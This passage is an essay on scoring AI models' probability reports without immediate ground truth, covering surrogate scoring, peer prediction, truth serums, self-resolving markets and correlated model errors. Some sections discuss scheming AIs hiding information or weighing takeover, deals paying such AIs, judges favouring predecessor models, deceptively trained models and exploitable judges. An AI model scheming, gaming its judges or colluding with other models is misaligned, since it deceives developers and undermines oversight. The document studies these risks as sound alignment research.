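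Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, studied only the prediction step, using individuals instead of a panel and no random draw. They wanted to avoid having to collect large numbers of slow judgements. If checking the facts in a lecture takes five hours, nobody will collect millions of such checks, but quick reactions to lectures are plentiful. Volunteers estimated the probability that a numerical comparison or a politician's claim was true. They answered within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise the answer twice, taking up to about four minutes for a comparison and eight for a claim. Algorithms trained on a mixture of fast and slow answers then had to predict other slow answers.

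On the comparisons, predicting 50% every time had a mean squared error of 0.138. The best algorithm reached 0.098 when its training data included all the available slow answers and 0.112 when it included only 3% of them, so it kept about two thirds of the improvement. This is encouraging for a company that can afford few panel verdicts, but Evans and colleagues call the dataset problematic. The slow answers differed less from the fast ones than they had hoped. The best algorithms also used people's answers to the same question, not its text, so they could not have predicted the verdict on a program that nobody had looked at.

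The experiment also included a predictor that had the correct answers and predicted that everyone would end up certain of them. Its error was 0.216, much higher than the error from predicting 50% every time. People often stay unsure or get the answer wrong, so a good forecaster of their judgements has to account for both.

The web page for Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* project connects the work to a longer plan in which fast systems learn to predict the judgements of people who receive more and more assistance. If earlier versions of the same systems provide that assistance, each panel of people can judge better than the last. But the systems can also pass mistakes they learned in one round on to the next panel.

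### Regrading stored answers

Developers can also keep a model's answers until a better judge exists. Friedl and colleagues give a historical example of a new instrument settling an old question. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was too faint to see with the naked eye. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, one degree from the predicted position.

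In 2026, for example, an AI model might report an 80% chance that a program is free of exploitable flaws. The developers store the program, the report, and the model's reasoning and weights, along with a written definition of a flaw. In 2028, a stronger model or a new analysis tool examines the program without access to the report, and the developers use its verdict to score the report.

By the time future experts or stronger models can judge an answer, newer models will have replaced the one that gave it, so the score is of limited use for training, like the outcome of a ten-year forecast. A quicker option is to have the strongest model available today, with hours of computing time and every tool, judge the claims of a small, fast model, which gives verdicts within a day. This doesn't help with the strongest model's own reports, because no stronger model exists yet to judge them.

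Later tools may also settle some answers more easily than others. Discarding the undecided cases would then bias the reports, as it can when drug failures go unreported. If a tool finds the flaw in 80% of flawed programs but can prove only 20% of sound programs sound, a model that is 70% confident that a program is sound does best by reporting 37%. The developers can avoid this by asking whether the tool will find a flaw before the end of 2028. That question always has an answer, though the answer depends on the tool as much as on the program.

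### Correcting for random mistakes

A judge's random mistakes pull the best report towards 50%, as a resolver's do. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, a model that is 95% confident a proof is sound gets its best expected score by reporting 86%.

If a reviewer's mistakes are one-sided, they bias the model's reports in one direction. Suppose a reviewer passes every correct program but also passes 40% of flawed ones. A model that is 70% confident that a program is correct should then report an 82% chance that the reviewer will pass it (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82).

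If developers know the judge's error rates, they can change the score so that the model's credence in the claim is the best report again. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted the method from research on training with mislabelled data. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the judge rejects a true claim and *e*₀ the chance that the judge accepts a false one. For a report *q* and an ordinary proper score *S*, the corrected scores after the verdicts "yes" and "no" are

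$$\varphi(q,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1)-e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_0-e_1},\qquad
\varphi(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(q,0)-e_0\,S(q,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

With both error rates at 10%, a "yes" pays 1.125 *S*(*q*, 1) − 0.125 *S*(*q*, 0), and a "no" pays the same with the two scores exchanged. If the claim is true, the judge says "yes" nine times in ten, and the average payment is

$$0.9\,\varphi(q,1)+0.1\,\varphi(q,0)=S(q,1).$$

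This equals what the model would have received if scored against the truth. The same holds for a false claim, so the judge's mistakes cancel on average whatever the model reports. The table gives the expected Brier penalties when the model's credence is 95%.

| Report | Scored directly against the verdict | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.1204 | 0.0556 |
| 95% | 0.1285 | 0.0475 |

Alternatively, developers can keep the original score and convert the report, which Wang and Yu call forward correction. If the model reports 95%, the developers turn it into 86% and score the 86% against the verdict. Honest reports still earn the best expected score. However, conversion shrinks the distance between any two reports to 0.8 of its size, so the expected penalty for a misreport under the Brier score is only 0.64 as large, and questions with unreliable judges count for less in training.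 Liu and Chen's correction keeps the full penalty but works badly with the log score, because a report of 100% earns an infinite reward whenever the judge agrees. Converted reports stay between 10% and 90% in this example, which rules out infinite rewards and infinite losses.

Neither method recovers the information lost to the judge's mistakes. Liu and Chen's correction widens the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁). For a model with a credence of 95%, a judge who errs 10% of the time makes the variance of the score about four times as large as it would be if the true answer were used. At an error rate of 40%, the variance is about 127 times as large, so developers would need that many times more questions to measure the average score equally well. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the verdict is unrelated to the truth and no correction exists.

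### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The correction requires the error rates, which are hard to get. Wang and Yu describe the problem in the SCORE programme, which asked hundreds of researchers to forecast whether 3,000 studies would replicate, although only a small fraction would ever have a real replication test. *Replication Markets* (2020) considers surrogate scores for such forecasts and says the remaining challenge is to find a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known.

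Developers can measure a judge's error rate by planting cases with known answers, such as programs with a deliberately inserted flaw. If the judge gets 20 of 200 planted cases wrong, the estimated rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the true rate is 14%, correcting for 10% makes 90.5% the best report for a credence of 95%, which is a tolerable distortion. The distortion can be larger even when the estimated overall rate is right. Suppose the judge errs on 2% of easy proofs and 30% of hard ones, for an average of 10%. After a correction for 10%, a model with a credence of 95% would maximize its expected score by reporting about 73% on a hard proof and 100% on an easy one.

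Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without any known answers. In the simplest case, two judges make independent mistakes at the same rate *e*, so they agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². If they agree on 82% of claims, each is wrong 10% of the time. The full method allows different rates for true and false claims, and calculates them from how often one, two and three judges say "yes". It also requires knowing whether most claims are true, because good judges of mostly true claims produce the same pattern of answers as judges who are usually wrong about mostly false claims.

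This method assumes that judges make mistakes independently. Suppose every judge accepts proofs that contain a certain subtle gap, and 10% of the claims have such proofs. If the judges make no other mistakes, they always agree, so the estimated error rate is zero.

No scoring formula can correct such a mistake without outside information. The judges would accept proofs of this type whether the proofs were sound or the gap was fatal. A score computed from the report and the verdict would therefore treat the two cases identically, so it can't favour "sound" in the first and "unsound" in the second. A model that understands the gap and knows the judges will miss it does best by reporting 100% in both cases. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluation simulators concerns the same danger. Planted cases would reveal the mistake only if someone already suspected the gap and planted proofs that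 contain it.

### When a later judge deserves trust

The main advantage of a later judge is evidence that didn't exist when the model answered. By then, a mathematician may have found a counterexample to a proof, or an attacker may have broken into a program. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, evaluators who had seen the result of a purchase rewarded better advice than those who hadn't. Extra time alone is less certain to help. Evans and colleagues found that slow judgements were only slightly more accurate than fast ones on average, but the slow judgements took just a few minutes, so we can infer little from them about what a panel could do in a day.

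A later judge can also be independent, meaning that the model's answer cannot influence the verdict. This is easy to arrange when the question is about someone else's program, but harder when the question is whether the model's own proof or essay is good, because the judge then has to read it. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested automatic ways of comparing a text with a reference answer, using peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They manipulated the texts without adding relevant content, for example by appending empty sentences or restating every claim in its strongest form. Scores from language-model judges correlated best with human ratings but were open to such manipulation. Measures of how much information a text shares with the reference were more robust. A judge can therefore perform very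 well on ordinary answers and still be a poor source of rewards, because training reinforces answers that the judge overrates.

Another difficulty is that stronger models are often trained on much of the same text as the model they judge. If a false claim about a programming library is common on the internet, both models may reproduce it, and a wrong answer published by the first model in 2026 can become training text for its judge in 2028. Adding judges helps only with the mistakes they don't share. Three judges with independent error rates of 10% reach a wrong majority verdict 2.8% of the time. If they still have 10% error rates but are all wrong on the same 6% of claims, and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6.5% of the time, and adding more such judges cannot bring this below 6%.

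A judge might also favour a related model, for instance because it recognises and prefers that model's style. Hiding the reported number keeps the judge from favouring it, but the judge could still favour a proof written in a familiar style. More speculatively, a judge might deliberately protect its predecessor. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), doubt that successive AI systems with their own goals would usually have the same ones, and suggest changing major parts of the training, such as the data, to make shared goals less likely. Different data should also reduce shared mistakes, which are the more ordinary risk.

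These objections matter least when the judge produces something that others can check. An engineer can run an attack on a program and see whether it works, and a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. A verdict of "no flaw found" can't be checked this way, so developers have to rely on the judge's ability to find flaws. They can therefore trust verdicts that come with a demonstration the most, but training on those alone would bias the reports, as selection did with the analysis tool.

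### Promising an AI payment for true reports

Training on a verdict changes the model's weights whether or not the model anticipates the verdict. A promise of later payment works only if the model wants what the developers offer, believes they will deliver it, and sees that its report affects the result.

Stastny and his co-authors propose such promises for "early schemers", AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a realistic chance of taking control. Such an AI might know, but not want to reveal, that its training has failed to make it safe or that the company's network has a security hole. The company would offer to donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI can't itself make a legal contract. If the AI agrees, the company trains it on documents about the deal, so that it also knows about the agreement in other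 conversations, and the AI then provides its information. Most of the money stays in escrow until later investigators, with stronger trusted models and better tools for examining a model's internals, can decide whether the AI kept its side of the deal. If it did, it can direct the money to any harmless purpose.

Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025) extends this to help given without any negotiation. A company would promise that if it later discovers an AI helped it in a way that harmed the AI's own interests, it will share enough of the benefit for the AI not to regret helping. To make a later investigation possible, the company should save the AI's weights and, ideally, the prompts.

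These proposals pay for help rather than for calibrated probabilities. For example, *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) suggests letting an AI decide how to spend $1 billion in return for convincing evidence that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developers' goals. If only one answer pays, an AI without such goals has a reason to fake the evidence. A proper score would reduce this problem. The company could ask the AI for the probability that a later investigation will find it misaligned, and pay by the Brier score whatever the investigators conclude, so that a correct "no" earns as much as a correct "yes". The payment for a confession must still outweigh what the AI loses by confessing, such as its chance of avoiding retraining. An AI that values each further dollar less would also move its reports towards 50%, unless the company pays in lottery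 tickets.

The promise is worth less to an AI that doubts it. Finnveden's notes roughly illustrate this with an offer of half of all future resources. If people have a 50% chance of honouring the offer, and the AI halves that to 25% because it can't trust the evidence it sees, the offer is worth 12.5% of all future resources to the AI. That might be just enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success.

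Like selective scoring, doubt about payment distorts the report when it varies with the verdict. Suppose an AI thinks a new training method has a 30% chance of being safe. It expects the company to pay 80% of the time if investigators later find the method safe, but only 20% of the time if they find it unsafe, because that finding would embarrass the company. The AI maximizes its expected payment by reporting 63%. This is another reason to give the money to independent trustees in advance, since a company that holds the money can withhold it after a verdict it dislikes.

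An AI would have good reason to doubt an offer of money for a confession, because developers control most of what it sees and routinely test it in invented situations. Finnveden proposes that companies never fake such offers. They could also include a fixed string of text only in honest messages, and block outside users from sending it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea, but accepts that an AI might still reasonably doubt that a deal is genuine.

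Promises about the distant future are the hardest to believe. A reader of Finnveden's notes objected that no company can guarantee it will control the necessary resources, and that promising them anyway could damage trust in human promises generally. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verify soon and that need no long-term commitment. For reports, this would mean rewarding claims that a panel can check within weeks, such as the location of a security hole.

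Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal also needs someone who wants something. Stastny and his co-authors warn that a model might accept an offer for no particular reason, or fail to act on the agreement in its other conversations. They would therefore pay only if the AI was really scheming and able to help. Promising payment to a model with no lasting wants would achieve nothing, but training it on a panel's verdicts could still change what it reports.

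## Questions whose answer is never revealed

Some questions will never have an outcome, and no later judge can supply one. A pandemic happens only once, so nobody can observe how many people a country would have lost if it had closed its schools two weeks earlier. Vague or evaluative claims, such as whether a post is misleading or an essay insightful, lack an agreed test. Only the patient can observe how much pain a treatment caused. A question about the government of France in 2300 will be answered too late for a score to matter, and nobody would be left to record human extinction.

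Even when a government adopts a policy, the result may not answer the counterfactual question. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that death rates may be higher under an effective health measure, because governments may adopt it only when many people are already dying. A forecaster scored on deaths under the measure would learn this correlation rather than the measure's effect.

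A scoring rule *S*(*q*, *x*) scores a report *q* against an outcome *x*, but for these questions *x* is never known. If developers leave them unscored, every report earns the same reward, and if they record them all as "no", the best report is always 0%. Developers can use surrogate scores instead if they have a judge with known error rates. Without such a judge, they can still compare reports across forecasters or across related questions.

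### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it predicts someone else's answer. Suppose 10% of the posts on a website are misleading. A reader finds a misleading post misleading 80% of the time and a sound post misleading 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who finds a post misleading should expect a 43% chance that a second reader will call it misleading, while a reader who finds it fine should expect only a 12% chance of that.

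Rewarding readers for agreement would fail here because a reader who finds the post misleading has a 57% chance of matching the second reader by saying "fine". Peer prediction instead turns each answer into a forecast of the chance that the second reader says "misleading", which is 43% for an answer of "misleading" and 12% for "fine". It then scores that forecast against the second reader's answer. Under the Brier score, a reader who finds the post misleading expects a smaller penalty for saying so (0.245) than for saying "fine" (0.343).

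Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no reader gains by lying if the others are honest. This requires the readers to share beliefs about posts and other readers, and the organiser to know those beliefs. But there are other equilibria, such as everyone saying "fine" without reading anything, which brings a penalty of only 0.014, compared with an average of 0.127 for honest readers.

Srinivasan and colleagues note that the usual remedy relies on many similar questions. In a simple version, two readers gain a point if they agree about the same post and lose a point if their answers about two different posts match. Honest readers agree about 81% of the time on the same post and 72% on different posts, so they gain 0.09 points on average. Readers who always say "fine" score zero.

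### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, works even if the organiser doesn't know the shared beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A respondent who answers *k* and predicts the shares *y* receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j},$$

where *x̄* is the actual share of each answer and *ȳ* is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second is a proper score for the prediction, and it reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction matches the actual shares.

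In a large group of honest readers like those above, the first term takes these values.

| Answer | If the post is misleading (80% call it misleading) | If the post is sound (10% call it misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| "Misleading" | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| "Fine" | −1.14 | 0.06 |

Because most posts are sound, a reader who finds the post misleading gives only a 47% chance that it is. Under the Bayesian truth serum, that reader expects a score of 0.26 for answering "misleading" and −0.50 for answering "fine". A reader who finds the post fine expects −0.26 for "misleading" and 0.03 for "fine". Both therefore expect to score best by answering honestly, provided that the group is large, its members share the same prior beliefs and the others are honest. Readers report an opinion and a prediction about other people, so neither report states the 47% credence.

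If everyone answers "fine" and predicts that everyone will, both terms of the score are zero. When the two terms have equal weight, the group's scores always add up to zero, so the group as a whole does as well as it would by answering honestly. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, also point out that a group whose members all give the opposite of their real answer earns the same as an honest one.

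### Reciprocal scoring

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for forecasts that cannot be checked. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and members of each group earn more the closer their forecasts are to the other group's median.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that closing schools earlier would have reduced deaths by at least a tenth. She thinks the other group's median is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. If her penalty is the squared distance between her report and that median, her best report is the average, 30%. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if forecasters expect the other group's honest median to equal their own credence on average.

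A forecaster who knows something the others don't does better by reporting what she expects them to say, as with scoring against a later forecast. The two groups could also earn perfect scores by both reporting 50%, or the figure in a well-known newspaper article. Keeping the groups apart prevents an explicit agreement, but both may still choose the same obvious number. Srinivasan and colleagues write that there have been few experiments with such mechanisms, including the one by Karger's team, and that the results are mixed.

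### Self-resolving prediction markets

In the market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and each state a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, *r*, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from *q*′ to *q* receives

$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'},$$

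and the last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead. If a forecaster raises the probability from 50% to 70% and the market closes at 80%, she earns 0.17. If it closes at 40%, she loses 0.17.

If later forecasters believe an honest report and add their own evidence to it, the reporter's expectation of the final forecast equals her own credence, so wanting to match the final forecast is not in itself a reason to lie. But exaggerating can push the final forecast towards certainty, which makes it easier to match. The design therefore needs enough later forecasters to limit each person's influence. If each forecaster has a private clue that points the right way 80% of the time, then by the paper's bound, 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of the reporter's credence, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time,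 the bound gives 149.

The proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral and share a common prior. It also assumes that their clues are independent given the true answer, and that no clue is too weak or too strong. In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the opening probability and earns zero because nobody improves on the previous report. Honest forecasters earn more on average. In a third, everyone swaps "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider both alternatives less plausible than honesty, but they had not yet tested the market with real forecasters.

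The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of self-resolving markets, which pay out at their own closing price, because nothing outside the market anchors that price. It discusses a market on scientific replications that correctly predicted 75% of the results. The organisers paid traders at the closing prices because the replications took too long. The market's accuracy doesn't support self-resolving markets, since the traders had believed that real results would decide their payments.

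### Scoring coherence

A developer can also check whether a single model's reports are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that closing schools earlier would have saved lives and a 50% chance that it would not. Under the betting construction, the model would pay 0.70 and 0.50 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays 1, so it would lose 0.20 either way. Changing the reports to 60% and 40% removes this loss. It also lowers the sum of the two Brier penalties by 0.02 whether the claim is true or false, so the developer can know that the correction improves the score without learning the answer.

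Daniel Paleka and colleagues used such guaranteed losses to measure how consistent language-model forecasters are, and found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Consistency is therefore useful for spotting careless forecasters, but this correlation among existing models may not hold for models trained on the consistency measure.

A set of reports can be coherent even if every one of them is badly wrong. Suppose neither closing schools earlier nor closing borders earlier would have saved lives, and a model reports the following probabilities.

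| Claim | Model's report | An equally coherent report |
|---|---|---|
| Closing schools earlier would have saved lives | 90% | 10% |
| Closing borders earlier would have saved lives | 90% | 10% |
| Both would have | 85% | 5% |
| At least one would have | 95% | 15% |

In both columns, the sum of the first two probabilities minus the third equals the fourth, as the rules of probability require, so a penalty for incoherence is zero for both. Yet every claim is false, and the first column's average Brier penalty is 0.81. A model could also get a perfect coherence score by inventing one consistent story and giving every claim in it a probability of 100%.

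### Training a model against sycophancy with the truth serum

In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train language models to resist pressure from users. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's stated opinion, and used 800 of them for training. For each question, the small model SmolLM3-3B produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". They used the serum to score each response against all 64, including itself, and trained the model using GRPO with these scores as rewards, without using any correct answers.

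The idea is that the model has its own view of the question, but some of its responses give the user's view instead. If the group's predictions account for this, an answer that just repeats the user's opinion scores lower on average than one based on the model's own view. Mytsyk and colleagues prove this for very large groups under strong assumptions, including that the responses behave like rational agents trying to maximise their scores.

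On 100 test questions, the serum reduced the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without pressure fell by 2 points. Directly rewarding correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 5%, so the serum did about as well without an answer key. However, the serum used roughly 80 times as much computing as the two supervised methods in the comparison.

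This success did not carry over well to other models. The share of changed answers rose slightly under the ordinary prompt for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell by 9 points for Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose which saved version to test. On a separate test with pressure over several turns, all five models held their position longer on average, though the gains were clear for only three. The researchers ran each experiment once.

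The theory also doesn't fully explain the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions, which gives no direct reason to choose one answer over another, still reduced changed answers by nearly 14 points. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model settle on a single answer, and its accuracy under pressure fell by 29 points. Once all the responses agree and predict that agreement, their rewards are equal, so GRPO has no difference to learn from and the model keeps giving the same answer.

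The robust Bayesian truth serum, a variant with stronger guarantees for small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy. Another method, Peer Truth Serum, has weaker guarantees but reduced changed answers by 15 points. It rewards an answer for matching another response, and the reward is larger when the model has seldom given that answer before. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the larger reward for rarer answers matters most, but note that the robust version's noisier rewards could also explain its failure.

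At best, the serum recovers the answer the model would have given without pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's own view were wrong, the reward would preserve the error.

### Scoring answers by what they help to predict

Free-form answers need a different version of peer prediction, because two correct explanations rarely use the same words. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a third model, the expert, to estimate how likely participant A's answer is before and after the expert reads participant B's answer. B's reward is the increase in log probability. For example, if reading B's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 30%, B's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

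If the estimates are accurate, the average of this reward over many questions equals the mutual information between the answers, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. Xu and colleagues use a standard theorem to explain why such measures should resist padding and flattery. Editing an answer without new evidence about the question cannot increase the information it shares with an independent text. In their tests of text-evaluation metrics, comparing texts statement by statement gave the most reliable estimates of mutual information.

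Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model did, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The same method had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can undo deceptive training than that it can improve an ordinary model.

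Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a participant's answer, whether honest or deceptive, has less effect on the predictions of an expert that can solve the problem alone. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Direct judgements from a model of 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness.

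The method can also reward deception when more than one participant is deceptive. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A smaller expert was more resistant to this, though not reliably when three of the four were deceptive. The main theorem covers only cases where a single participant deviates from honest reporting, and it assumes that all participants share the same prior beliefs.

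A second theorem allows different priors if the pools of participants and experts are large and representative. Suppose knowing one answer changes the probability of another by at most a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and priors differ by at most the same factor. For a four-option question, keeping the gain from lying to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would then take about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the training experiment had only four participants and one expert.

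Other projects use models to supervise one another. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* describes a method that trains no weights. Several different base models judge a generator's answers and earn scores based on mutual information. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune several models using the models' combined answer as the target. This helps only when the combined answer is better than the individual ones.

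### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Suppose ten people each judge claims correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. If they all call a claim true, and it was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the odds that it is true are about a million to one. If ten copies of a model are also right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their agreement gives odds of only four to one, the same as one copy's answer.

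Copies of a model share their weights, and different models share much of their training text. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per question from each of five models and tried five ways of combining them. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer across four sets of questions. On forecasting questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, no method did better than chance. In a separate test on mathematics problems, when several models got the same problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

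One of the five methods, much like the truth serum, chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more common than the models had predicted. This can correct a mistaken majority only if an informed minority knows the answer and foresees the majority's mistake. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on a small set of expert-level questions, but no better than chance on the other sets.

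Some of the similarity between models does not come from shared facts. The researchers showed models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D, so there was no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Making one model's sampling more random also adds little variety. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

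Shared errors undermine each of the mechanisms above. If every copy believes a common myth, reading one copy's false answer makes another's easier to predict, so peer prediction rewards the false answer. The truth serum gives unanimous copies no reason to change their answers, and reciprocal scoring rewards them for matching each other. In a self-resolving market, four copies might each treat the same piece of evidence as new. If that evidence is right 80% of the time, counting it four times would raise the market's probability from 50% to 99.6%, although the evidence supports only 80%.

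Letting models talk to each other doesn't reliably correct such errors. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested groups of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that some groups confidently agreed on false claims. How the models were connected had little effect on what the group concluded. Larger models may behave differently, so the paper suggests checking how a pair of models drifts on claims known to be false before using the model in a group.

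Developers can reduce the problem by using different base models and giving each one different documents, so that their reports contain some independent evidence. They can't measure how well this works on questions without known answers, so they have to test it on questions with known answers and assume that the result carries over. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption, because the correlation between average peer-prediction score and average accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

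## Events that the scorer may not survive

If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to reward the forecasters who predicted it or penalize those who ruled it out. A weaker version of this problem arises whenever an event makes a score less likely to be delivered. The earlier formula for scores whose delivery depends on the outcome covers both cases.

In that formula, *a* and *b* are the chances that the developer pays the score if the event happens and if it does not. For a forecaster with credence *p*, dividing the expected payment by the overall chance of payment, which the report can't affect, gives the ordinary expected score of someone whose credence is

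$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore *p*′, the probability of the event given that the forecaster gets paid.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening. It is certain to be paid if the event doesn't happen, but has only a 25% chance of being paid if it does. Its best report is then 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. If *a*, the chance of payment when the event happens, is zero, the best report is 0% whether the forecaster's credence is 1% or 99%. A forecaster that only survivors can pay therefore does best to report that extinction will not happen, whatever it believes.

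A payment that arrives but has lost much of its value has the same effect. If money is worth a quarter as much after a disaster, the forecaster should again report 6%. Paying in lottery tickets doesn't help, because the prize loses value too. The distortion can also raise the reported probability. An employee who would lose her job in a recession might value each dollar twice as much then. If she thought a recession was 30% likely, she would do best by reporting 46%.

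### Failed companies, closed platforms and missing records

Suppose a bank asks its analysts how likely it is to fail within a year and promises bonuses for accuracy. If the bank fails, its creditors will probably take the bonus fund, leaving the analysts a 10% chance of payment. An analyst who thinks the bank has a 20% chance of failing then maximizes their expected bonus by reporting about 2%. The bank can avoid this by giving the money to an outside trustee at the start.

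A forecasting platform that closes because of a crisis creates the same bias, but one that closes for unrelated reasons can push reports upwards. Suppose a platform asks whether certain ministers will resign by a deadline, and closes before that date. It will have scored some resignations but none of the cases where a minister stayed.

Timing also caused the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found in Good Judgment Open's rule, which averaged a forecaster's daily penalties over the time a question stayed open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year. The early forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't, so the best early report is 74%. Adding up the daily penalties instead of averaging them would remove the distortion. In a more extreme example, the event has a 1% chance of happening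 within a day, and otherwise the question runs for two years. Sempere and Lawsen put the best report at 99.86%, but the correct figure is about 88%, because they entered the credence as 1 instead of 0.01.

Forecasters can create such weights by ignoring distant rewards. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on a question about an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. A "yes" would soon earn him many points, but the question would probably take five years to resolve "no", and by then he wouldn't care. For him *b* is close to zero, so he has reason to report near 100% at almost any credence.

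Outcomes can affect which questions stay in a data set, even when no one intends it. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that a resolver can't settle, which biases forecasts when one answer is harder to confirm. Some events destroy the evidence that a resolver needs. For example, a civil war may close a country's newspapers. If questions about the war are discarded as a result, a model trained on the rest would learn to report too low a risk of war.

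### Correcting for missing outcomes

If a developer knows *a* and *b* and both are above zero, dividing the payments by them restores the incentive. The developer pays *S*(*q*, 1)/*a* after a "yes" and *S*(*q*, 0)/*b* after a "no", and the expected payment becomes

$$pa\,\frac{S(q,1)}{a}+(1-p)b\,\frac{S(q,0)}{b}=p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

In the example with *a* = 0.25, the forecaster receives four times the usual score when the event happens and the forecaster can still be rewarded. A developer who overestimates *a* corrects too little. If the developer believes *a* is 0.5 and doubles the score, a forecaster with a credence of 20% maximizes its expected score by reporting 11%. Very small values of *a* are impractical even when known, because at 0.001 the reward would depend on rare scores a thousand times the normal size.

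For a data set, developers can estimate the rates by investigating a random sample of the discarded questions, provided that more effort can uncover the outcomes. Suppose a resolver settles 100 questions as "yes" and 720 as "no" and drops 180. Staff investigate 45 of the dropped questions and find 25 events that happened and 20 that did not. Scaled up, this suggests that the resolver dropped 100 events and 80 non-events, so *a* is 100/200 = 0.5 and *b* is 720/800 = 0.9. In training, each recorded "yes" should then have a weight of 1/*a* = 2 and each recorded "no" a weight of 1/*b* ≈ 1.11.

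Medical statisticians have a similar problem with censored survival data, where some patients' records end before the researchers learn when they died. Suppose 30% of patients with a disease die within a year, 15% in the first six months and 15% in the next six. The study followed half of the patients for only six months because they joined late, but their risk is the same as everyone else's. Which report of the one-year risk earns the best expected score depends on the scoring method.

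| Treatment of patients whose one-year outcome is unknown | Best report of the one-year risk |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 39% |
| Count them as survivors | 22.5% |
| Brier score with inverse weights | 30% |
| Log score adapted to partial records | 30% |

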